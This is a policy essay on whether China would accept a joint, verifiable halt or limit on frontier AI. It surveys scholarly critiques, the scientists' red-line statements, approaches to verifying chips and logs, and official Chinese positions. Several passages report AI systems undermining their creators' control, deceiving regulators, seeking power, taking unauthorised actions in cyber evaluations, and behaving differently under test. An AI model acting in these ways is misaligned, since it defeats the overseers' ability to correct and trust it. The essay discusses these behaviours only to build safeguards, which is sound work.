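People who favour an international limit often take nuclear control as their model. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, both associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that this model would make AI less useful without making it safe. Their article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear analogy"), appeared in a Chinese journal of international politics in 2025.

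They name two errors. The "disruptive technology" error is to group AI with nuclear technology because both have the power to transform the world. Su and Jia reply that what the two share is only that each stood out from the other technologies of its time, which says little about how either one works. They find three differences that matter for control:

- **Spread.** Governments kept nuclear research in secret, closely guarded laboratories and limited its uses. AI depends on open research, and its value comes from wide use in ways that nobody can list beforehand.
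- **Risk.** Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but may not know where it is. With AI, neither regulators nor anyone else can accurately foresee what the risks are or where they will appear. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance".
- **Control.** Nuclear safety calls for a central authority. AI already has a patchwork of national laws, audits, risk grades and supervised trials, and they see little reason to expect it to merge into one system.

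They also think the comparison does political damage by turning AI into a matter of national security, which pushes research into secrecy and strengthens the case against open models. It may even lead governments to spend so heavily on AI that they miss the next important technology. Su and Jia point out that as late as 2022 many people still doubted AI's power to transform society.

The "Cold War" error is to treat the United States and China like the United States and the Soviet Union, which had almost no economic ties and competed for global dominance. Su and Jia describe today's world as multipolar, with China and the US closely tied through trade and supply chains. They think a deal modelled on the Cold War would ignore every other country. Nuclear inspectors could also watch for scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium, whereas algorithms and data spread easily. Su and Jia cite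 the US export rules of January 2025, which aimed to deny China advanced chips, model weights and cloud computing, as an example of Cold War thinking, and say the rules would speed up China's own chip industry.

Su and Jia did not discuss the pause letter or any draft treaty, and they are less alarmed than Xue. They think the nuclear comparison has inflated public fear, and they want experts to keep the debate from centring on superintelligence or doomsday. Not all Chinese scholars dislike the comparison. Xue used it at the Washington meeting, according to his institute.

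### What follows for a treaty

Su and Jia's objections apply directly to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which inspectors would track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. But Su and Jia underrate how well chips suit this purpose. Small groups can copy and adapt a model, but they can't train the most capable ones without huge numbers of chips. Su and Jia say that computing power became a bottleneck when large language models took over, and add that such changes are hard to predict. This unpredictability is a better argument against the treaty, because a halt may have to last decades and chips may not remain the bottleneck for that long. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would restrict research to address it. Su and Jia would probably regard that as proof that the nuclear model leads to secrecy and control over science.

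They also say regulators should control the components that let AI spread, not its final form and functions. Advanced chips and model weights are obvious candidates, so this advice is hard to reconcile with their own criticism of American export controls. It also conflicts with Gao's rule, which judges a finished system by what it can do.

"Common ignorance" is also a difficulty for Gao. He and Gong assume that regulators can tell risky systems from safe ones, while Su and Jia say nobody can accurately predict the risks. Su and Jia conclude that society should learn to live with uncertainty and keep adjusting its rules, and they add that AI also has stabilising effects. A supporter of a slowdown could start from the same ignorance and conclude that people need more time to learn. Which conclusion is better depends on whether the worst mistakes could be reversed, which Su and Jia do not examine.

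Their strongest objection to a treaty is their fear that controls modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would remind countries of its limits on latecomers and encourage them to race ahead before the rules were settled. That treaty recognises only states that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear powers. China, which first tested one in 1964, qualified, but India, which did so in 1974, did not. Governments negotiating a limit on AI training would similarly have reason to train their largest models before it took effect. The risk is greatest when talks are long and public and the final limit exempts existing models, as a cap on new training runs would. The 2023 letter gave laboratories much less opportunity to race ahead, because it asked them to stop immediately.

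## On what terms would Chinese scholars accept a joint, verifiable limit?

The Chinese scholars who have proposed terms want China and the United States to start with a few dangers that both fear, write the rules together, and keep safety from becoming another part of their rivalry. Several senior computer scientists have gone further and signed joint statements calling for regulators to shut down or hold back individual AI systems that become too dangerous. None of these texts endorses a general halt to frontier AI, and no Chinese scholar appears to have published a plan for verifying one.

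Sun Chenghao and Gong Ke stated their terms in reply to American calls for a slowdown. The other texts are about cooperation in general, so they are better evidence of what kind of limit their authors could accept than of what those authors thought about any particular call.

### Begin with risks that neither country wants

Three days after Amodei published his September 2026 essay, Sun told Lianhe Zaobao that the US and China could still gradually build effective mechanisms if they started with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants. He said the room for cooperation would keep shrinking if any mention of safety made people think of relative advantage and technology restrictions. He and Zhu Feida, the Singapore computer scientist, agreed that the two countries needed a minimum of cooperation and communication despite their distrust. Both were wary of the American version of cooperation,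 which the newspaper described as clearly asymmetric.

Few risks pass all of Sun's tests. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus probably does. Neither government wants one, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which is a useful and narrow safeguard. Inspectors could check the screening by ordering harmless fragments that ought to set off an alarm. Cyberattacks are harder, because both governments fear criminals with AI hacking tools but each presumably wants to keep its own. Neither government wants to lose control of an AI system, but there is no agreed way to verify that a system is under control. Loss of control, the risk that worries most advocates of a halt, is therefore not among the easiest to start with.

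Sun had been less specific a year earlier. According to Chen and Chen in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*, he told a 2025 forum in Hong Kong that China and the United States could find common ground on rules for military AI and global governance of universal challenges. He added that tension between them made effective cooperation "logically difficult".

Cooperation on biological risk already has some organised support. In February 2026, after a series of Track II talks between experts who do not represent their governments, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026). They asked the international community to cooperate on preventing terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing biology, and to assess new risks jointly, including those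 where AI meets the life sciences.

### What Xiao Qian wants the two governments to discuss

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, has published the longest Chinese list of topics for the official talks. Her article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* on 31 August 2026, before Amodei's essay. She took the article's three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the dangers of advanced AI.

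She thought preventing misuse by non-state actors offered the clearest chance of early results. The governments could agree which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled attacks, and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. They could also adopt compatible methods of labelling AI-generated content and work together against fraud. To address malfunctions of frontier systems, she wanted a joint technical group to meet regularly and compare methods of evaluation, pre-release testing and incident reporting. She thought her last category, systemic risks to society such as harm to children and job losses, might be the least politically sensitive.

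Xiao also worried that a technical failure could start a crisis. If an AI system launched a cyber operation nobody had intended, the other government might mistake it for a deliberate attack and have little time to check. She proposed that relevant agencies in each country name an emergency contact, and that the two governments build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

Her political conditions were modest. She wanted governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, and to stop interpreting every AI development as a move in their rivalry. She also wanted researchers to be able to meet without endangering their future travel or their institutions. She did not require existing chip controls to be lifted first. She criticised Beijing too, for failing to publish a clear agenda and so leaving Washington to shape the talks.

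Xiao's article does not propose a cap on training, a slowdown or a halt. Voluntary lists would also be weak without a way to catch violations, which she does not discuss. Her proposals would, however, make it easier for the two governments to discuss a limit later.

### Gong Ke's question about accidents

At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong said the two governments should put their incident-notification mechanism into practice by aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which incidents companies must report, according to the Free Press Journal. These choices would determine most of what the mechanism covers.

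In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS, cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations, none of which caused known harm. None of the 19 would count as accidents if the definition required harm, but all of them would if it covered any action outside an agent's instructions, and companies might then have to report so often that officials overlooked the serious cases. A workable definition probably has to include near misses, as aviation reporting does, but grade them by the harm they could have caused.

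A halt that started after a serious accident would need the same definitions, because without them each government could deny that an accident had occurred. Gong did not propose using them for that purpose. Gao Wen, on the same panel, said cooperation would speed up AI progress, so support for working with Washington is not evidence that a scholar wants to slow down.

### Who signed the scientists' joint statements

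The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped start in 2023, have produced five statements with more specific limits. The table lists the signatories based at Chinese institutions. The first four rows come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, Tsinghua University names only its own two professors, so other Chinese scholars may have signed.

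| Meeting | Scholars and researchers | People from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong | Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Edward Tian |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue, Fu Ying, Wang, Yang Yaodong, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Tang Jie, also a Tsinghua professor |
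| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu Ying, Xu Wei, Gao Qiqi, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Brian Tse | Zhu Yibo, Tian Tian |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Not known |

Zhang Ya-Qin may also belong in the Venice row, since a separate IDAIS participant directory lists him as a signatory. Yao is the only person in the table who certainly signed all five.

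Most of the signatories are computer scientists, though they also include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Gao Qiqi, who teaches at Fudan University's school of international relations. Sun, Xiao, Dong, Gong and Gao Wen are not on any of the first four lists. The scholars who signed the most detailed limits are therefore mostly not the ones who study the rivalry with Washington, and a proposal that satisfied one group might not satisfy the other.

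### What each statement would limit

The Oxford signatories, whose text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), wanted governments to define red lines for AI systems. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The Chinese version is slightly stricter than the English, adding that developers do this to obtain the regulator's approval. To check compliance, the signatories recommended registering powerful models, monitoring large data centres and requiring independent third-party audits.

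In Beijing five months later, the scientists proposed an initial list of lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself, or to build other systems at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and take part
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
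- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

The first line relates closely to the American debate about recursive self-improvement, but a company whose staff approved every step would not cross it, however fast the work went. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow such a company down. To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds. International auditors would assess each country's regulations, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets.

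The Venice signatories wrote the most about verification. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), governments would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. If a model passed one, its developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any "further training or deployment". The signatories also wanted states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities, which is essentially the condition Sun had set two years earlier.

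In Shanghai in 2025, the scientists warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. IDAIS summarises their demands as safety assurance from developers, "Global Verifiable Red Lines", and systems designed to be safe from the start. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes these red lines as behavioural, and the organisers refer to actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing red lines, by contrast, concerned what a system is *able* to do. Behaviour is easier to define and observe, but a rule based on it may take effect only after the system has misbehaved.

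The London statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"), is the narrowest. It focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Its signatories wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. The delay, which would not necessarily be permanent, would give people time to assess the risk and repair weak systems. The signatories thought it especially important for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. Many Chinese companies release such models, so the rule would affect them. The signatories asked leading countries to build their own evaluation capacity, but did not propose that one country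 check another's models.

### How close the statements come to a halt

None of the five amounts to a general halt, but the first three come closest. Under the Oxford text, a system that crossed a red line would be shut down, while other developers carried on. Under the Venice text, a developer could need expert approval to continue training a model above an early-warning threshold. If no developer could produce a convincing safety case, these rules would stop all training above the threshold without anyone declaring a pause. Russell accepted that consequence in 2023, when he said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the same text but put it more gently, speaking of cooperation and investment in safety research.

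Under this arrangement, a limit would apply when a model failed a test, and each country's regulators would judge the result. A Chinese regulator could approve a safety case that an American one would reject, or the reverse. The Venice signatories hoped that governments would eventually recognise each other's frameworks, which would require a good deal of agreement about what counts as proof of safety.

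The later statements make me doubt that red lines would work as an automatic brake. By April 2026 the London signatories reported that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. These abilities are uncomfortably close to two of the Beijing red lines, yet the signatories recommended testing, delayed release and restricted access, and did not ask anyone to shut a system down. The Beijing lines depend on words such as "substantially" and "serious", and nobody had turned those words into measurements that both governments accepted, so a developer could always argue that its model had not crossed a line.

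### What inspectors would need to see

To verify a halt, inspectors would need to know where the computing power is. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. Inspectors who knew where all the large groups of chips were would therefore know where a forbidden run could take place. Smaller runs are harder to catch, because 16 chips could pass 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires approval, in about 18 days.

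Dong points to the satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections of Cold War arms control as a model. Satellites would help less with AI chips, because a thousand of them fit into an ordinary building and use roughly as much power as a small factory. Inspectors would also need sales records and visits. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, and the Venice signatories mentioned mechanisms built into the chips. Both groups left open whether a government would share what it learned with a rival. There seems to be no published Chinese proposal for a joint register of chips.

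Export controls would make such a register awkward for China, because a company that had obtained restricted American chips would have to reveal them, and US officials could use the information against it or its suppliers. The two governments would probably have to agree to bar the register's use in enforcing trade rules. Sun treats keeping safety apart from export controls as a political condition, but it may also be a practical condition for counting chips at all.

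Inspectors would also have to tell whether a known group of chips was training a new model or running an old one. The Venice signatories hoped that states could one day verify each other's declarations of large training runs, partly through audit trails kept by software. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, though for models already in use. The same technique could cover training. A developer would compute a short digital fingerprint of each log entry and give it to an inspector, who could not reconstruct the entry from it. If the developer later changed the log, the fingerprints would no longer match.

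A fingerprint shows only that nobody altered the record afterwards. The developer could have written a false entry to begin with, or trained on chips that produced no record. Checking logs therefore works only alongside hardware checks. Dong adds that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, but says verification is still at an early stage.

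Finally, inspectors would need access to laboratories, because hardware records would not reveal a discovery that let developers train the same model with far less computation. The Venice signatories wanted independent auditors to have enough access to a developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify its claims, but they were writing about audits that a government requires of its own companies. The Beijing statement's international auditors would judge a country's regulations and would not necessarily enter any laboratory. No Chinese scholar appears to have written publicly about letting American inspectors into Chinese laboratories, or about the interviews and whistleblower programmes in the MIRI draft. Xiao describes researchers who worry about their reputations and ability to travel after an ordinary technical exchange, which suggests that such interviews would be hard to arrange.

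### Who would write the tests and do the checking

Chinese scholars have objected much more clearly to American control of the standards than to inspection itself. Dong argues that the danger of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos is judged mainly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Outsiders can't easily see whether anyone besides the developer assessed the model, and Dong says access to it depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. This doesn't prove a political motive, since a cautious company would also restrict a model that was good at hacking. Dong concedes that the risks are real, and that it is hard to separate describing a danger from justifying the exclusion of a competitor when the same words do both.

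Dong says "safety case" is one of the terms that have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", but the Venice statement, which Yao, Xue and Zeng signed, centres on safety cases. The two positions are compatible if Dong objects to who writes and judges the case. The Beijing signatories' plan to restrict market access supports this reading. Losing market access for failing a safety standard would do much the same harm as a trade sanction, and Xue and Fu Ying accepted it on the condition that an international audit made the decision.

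Dong proposes that scientists from China, the US, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere jointly choose which capabilities to test and what evidence to demand. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Dong thinks most proposals are wrong to begin with rebuilding trust, since Cold War inspections worked without it. Because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong admits that governments would still argue about where to put the red lines. The article does not name a body to do the checking.

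Any obvious choice of inspector would cause suspicion. Xiao reports that some people in Washington saw the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in 2026, as China's answer to an American initiative. They would be unlikely to accept its inspectors, just as Dong would object to American ones. The international body proposed in the Shanghai statement might avoid this problem, but the organisers don't explain in their summary who would run it.

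Sovereignty is harder to assess, because no Chinese scholar seems to have objected in print to foreign AI inspectors on that ground. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, issued at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, but it is an official text and does not apply the principle to inspections. The scholars' silence is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors, because nobody has yet made them a concrete offer.

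### The Western proposals measured against these terms

The texts together contain five conditions, though no single scholar has stated them all. A limit should bind both countries equally, have rules written by experts from both, be separate from export controls, be verifiable by each side, and begin with a narrow danger. Separation from export controls is the loosest condition, because Xiao asked only for no new restrictions just before talks. No scholar has rated the three proposals against these conditions, and Gao and Gong could still reject a proposal that met all five if it slowed AI in general.

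| Condition | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Met on paper: one threshold for all laboratories | Met by implication: nobody may build it | Not met: he expected his measures to widen the US lead |
| Shared rule-making | Unclear: laboratories and outside experts, with no country named | Unclear: scientific consensus, with no one named to judge it | Not met: begins with Anthropic and companies in democracies |
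| Separation from export controls | Met: proposes none, though existing US controls would remain | Met: proposes none, though existing US controls would remain | Not met: calls for tight chip controls in the same essay |
| Verification | Demanded, but without a method | Not addressed | Partly met: outside evaluators inside companies, but no way for China to check |
| Narrow scope | Partly met: short, but covers every model above the threshold | Met in its target, but without a clear boundary | Not met: concerns the general pace of frontier AI |

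## Would the Chinese government join a verifiable halt?

Only the government can accept the terms scholars propose, and it has neither proposed a halt to frontier AI nor publicly ruled one out. It rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026, but it has also warned repeatedly that people could lose control of AI and has agreed to discuss that danger with Washington. A verifiable halt looks unlikely any time soon, although no government seems to have tested this by offering Beijing one.

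### What officials said

The Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei on 14 September, two days after his essay. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also wanted all sides to promote AI that is open, inclusive and used for good. Neither account reports him saying whether AI was moving too fast. The Commerce Ministry was harsher. Stan reported that it called the essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

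The *Global Times* editorial compared the essay to a Cold War playbook, but *China Daily* was more open to agreement. Its editors saw the remarks by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance after chip curbs failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. They complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". But they also wanted China and the United States to "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. State newspapers usually stay close to official policy, but an editorial doesn't commit the government to anything.

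On the day the ministries attacked Amodei's proposal, China's standards authority released an updated AI safety framework, written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, which was Amodei's main worry, and called for "attention and vigilance" over the possibility that AI might develop faster than people could anticipate or control. It is not reported to have recommended slowing down.

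More senior officials had already spoken about loss of control. Premier Li Qiang told the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that the world could not ignore the growing risk of losing control of technology. According to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, he warned of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

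Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is less sure what he meant. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. She does not think the speech shows that China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that Western safety researchers do.

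Li and Xi both treated the speed of AI as a fact that governments must adapt to. They wanted rules, monitoring and emergency plans to catch up with the technology, whereas supporters of a halt would stop development until the rules are ready. Li and Xi are much closer to Gao Wen and Gong Ke on this than to the scientists who signed the 2025 statement.

### Refusing an American slowdown is not refusing every limit

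Officials objected to a plan that Americans had written and that Amodei expected to widen the US lead. That tells us little about how they would respond to a limit that both governments had written. Their positions on other kinds of limit differ a good deal:

| Kind of limit | Official Chinese position | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown designed by American companies, with chip controls on China | Rejected in September 2026 | Not applicable |
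| Rules and standards that both countries help to write | Repeatedly requested | Depends on the rules |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Agreed with President Biden in November 2024 | No method announced |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed in November 2026, according to the US | No method announced |
| Verifiable halt to training frontier AI | No public position | Not applicable |

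Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the request for joint rules most clearly in October, weeks after his government had dismissed Amodei's plan. He told two American visitors that China and the United States should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

The nuclear agreement shows that Beijing can accept a joint restriction on AI, but it is only weak evidence that Beijing would accept a halt. The agreement restricts a use of AI that both militaries already had good reason to avoid, and it requires no company to stop work. A halt would restrict development, cost money from the first day and depend on inspections.

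### How scholars reach decision-makers

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the most detailed account of the scholars' connections in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They explain that academics in China are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach officials. Officials also influence academics, because university presidents are generally Party officials and research priorities tend to follow national goals.

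Zeng Yi and Gao Wen sit on national AI committees, and Fu Ying has contacts from the foreign ministry. Xue Lan is an external adviser to the State Council and chaired the science ministry advisory body that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. Singer and colleagues mention no comparable post for Andrew Yao, but report that Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

Yao, Xue and Zeng also help to lead CnAISDA, which lists a Tsinghua address and phone number. It launched in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, after Chinese institutions had competed for months to become the country's safety institute. Instead of choosing one of them, the government backed a network of existing bodies. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it doesn't appear to test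 frontier models itself, though some of its members do.

Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development.

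It is much harder to establish whether this access changes policy. The norms that Xue's advisory body issued in 2021 called for ensuring that AI is "always under human control", and Xi used the same words in Shanghai in 2026. Xue's group may have introduced the idea, but officials could also have taken it from elsewhere, and "controllable" AI was already a common theme in Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues thought that a speech by Xi in 2025 suggested the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership.

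There is also evidence that the influence is limited. When regulators finalised their rules on generative AI in July 2023, they softened the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety, at a time when the Party wanted to revive growth after the pandemic. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They proposed judging the group's influence by two tests: whether top leaders took frontier safety seriously, and whether they then made concrete commitments. Xi's 2026 speech partly meets the first test. On commitments, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that China still imposed only "modest requirements" on the general-purpose models that companies build their products on.

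Even if these scholars had great influence, they might not use it to argue for a halt. Xue, who has the clearest advisory role, has not endorsed one. Gao opposes a general slowdown. Yao signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but there is no public record of whether he has recommended a ban to officials. People who hope worried scientists will persuade Beijing to stop may overestimate how many scientists with access to officials want a halt.

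### The signals MIRI collected

MIRI, which drafted the most detailed treaty for a halt, argues that Beijing might agree to coordinate. Seven of the twelve entries in its memo record official positions, and the other five concern CnAISDA or individual scholars. None of the official statements it quotes mentions a pause, a slowdown or a cap on training, and the strongest ones look weaker in context.

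Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest to the language of a halt when he told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The same sentence is about testing and evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle, so he seems to have meant that people should be able to shut down a system. A halt would require that ability, but wanting it doesn't imply support for a halt.

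At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang criticised the race itself, saying that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. This is the best quotation for MIRI's case, since a halt is one way to end reckless competition. But Ding proposed that all countries discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations, so that AI would do good rather than harm. Negotiations among all countries would probably take far longer than a deal between two.

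Li Qiang said in July 2025 that countries should form a global governance framework "as soon as possible". The headline of the news report that MIRI cites is about China's proposal for a new AI cooperation organisation. The organisation opened in Shanghai a year later, and Hajdari counts 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the US, Britain or the EU. Li was therefore promoting a Chinese-led institution as well as calling for coordination.

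In the same speech where he warned about loss of control, Xi also promoted open-source AI, which Hajdari reports he called a "historic opportunity". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took this to mean that Beijing was not ready to give up open models, despite its safety concerns. Open release would also make a halt harder to enforce.

MIRI also describes CnAISDA as "China's own AI safety institute", founded in June 2025. Singer and colleagues date the launch to February and describe a network with few domestic functions. MIRI's date is a small mistake, but its description could lead American readers to think CnAISDA can inspect Chinese companies.

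The memo does support MIRI's more modest claim that China has been willing to engage on AI governance for years. Chinese officials signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They have been more willing than the Trump administration to call publicly for international rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Beijing risks little by making such calls as long as Washington refuses, so they can't show what China would do if the US accepted.

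### Growth, distrust and the belief that China would not slow down

The Chinese government's desire for economic growth is probably the strongest reason to doubt that it would agree to a halt. Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government has treated AI as a source of growth and pushed businesses to adopt it. DeepSeek's chief executive soon met Li Qiang and Xi. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish, but also vigorous competition. In July 2026 Hajdari concluded that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down.

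A halt might slow growth less than this suggests. The draft treaty would stop new training runs above a threshold, but factories, hospitals and offices could keep using existing models. A cap at the American level could even favour Chinese laboratories. Beijing has also held companies back when it saw a political danger. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though Hajdari notes that the rules do not cover later changes. The government could therefore impose a halt on its own companies more easily than many other governments could, but it is unclear whether it would want to.

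The lock-in argument rests on distrust of American motives, which grew in November. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Sun Chenghao had warned about this link between safety and export controls, and the restrictions came during the month set aside for AI talks.

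The distrust is mutual, and it affects verification. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit") describes a US advisory warning that companies could face penalties under new Chinese regulations for checking their supply chains, and that China might stop some executives from entering or leaving. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the regulations do not target any country and accused Washington of double standards. Inspectors counting AI chips would have to trace supply chains and interview staff, so if the American reading is even partly right, they would need an exemption from Chinese law.

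China's effort to make its own chips also complicates verification, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the effort was probably many years behind. Today an inspector could learn a good deal from the sales records of American chip companies, but the more chips China makes itself, the more counting them would depend on access to Chinese factories. A verifiable halt may therefore get harder to arrange the longer both sides wait.

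Trump's fear that a slowdown would let China overtake the US assumes that China would keep going. He may be right, but he can't be basing this on a Chinese refusal, because Washington had not offered a halt. His belief also discourages anyone from making the offer that would test it.

### Does Beijing see a race with one winner?

Much of the American fear about China assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Some observers doubt that Beijing thinks this way. Astral Codex Ten, for example, doubts that the Chinese believe in recursive self-improvement. The specialists in the DigiChina forum don't make that claim, but their accounts are consistent with it. Arcesati says the leadership has high hopes for robots and agents that work alongside people and raise growth. Schaefer thinks China is betting that poorer countries, priced out of American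 models, will come to depend on Chinese ones. China could win those customers without being first to any particular capability.

If this is right, a ban on superintelligence alone should be easier for Beijing to accept than most Americans assume. China would be giving up something it was not pursuing, and Washington would have less reason to fear a secret Chinese project. But leaders who don't expect anyone to build a decisive system soon also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. They might sign a ban readily and then resist the checks that would make it verifiable. A cap on all large training runs would be harder to accept, because it would also cover the ordinary models China wants to sell.

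Beijing's view may also be changing. Lu explains that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models were far behind, but officials began to talk about it more as the models approached the frontier. The framework of 14 September suggests that at least some regulators now take recursive self-improvement seriously. Officials who became convinced could become more cautious, because a system that improves itself is more dangerous, or they could race harder, because the country that has it first might pull far ahead. Industrial policy is only indirect evidence of what leaders believe, and Xi's private view of superintelligence is unknown.

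### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Their officials held a first session in September, alongside trade negotiations. At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments promised to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments on these promises.

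The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text says "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not a negotiation over the kind of superintelligence that FLI wants to prohibit.

In November, Bessent said the governments were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, which suggests that it was not yet working. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Xiao Qian also proposed this, and it would help prepare for a limit, since the two sides can't agree that a model is too dangerous if they test it differently.

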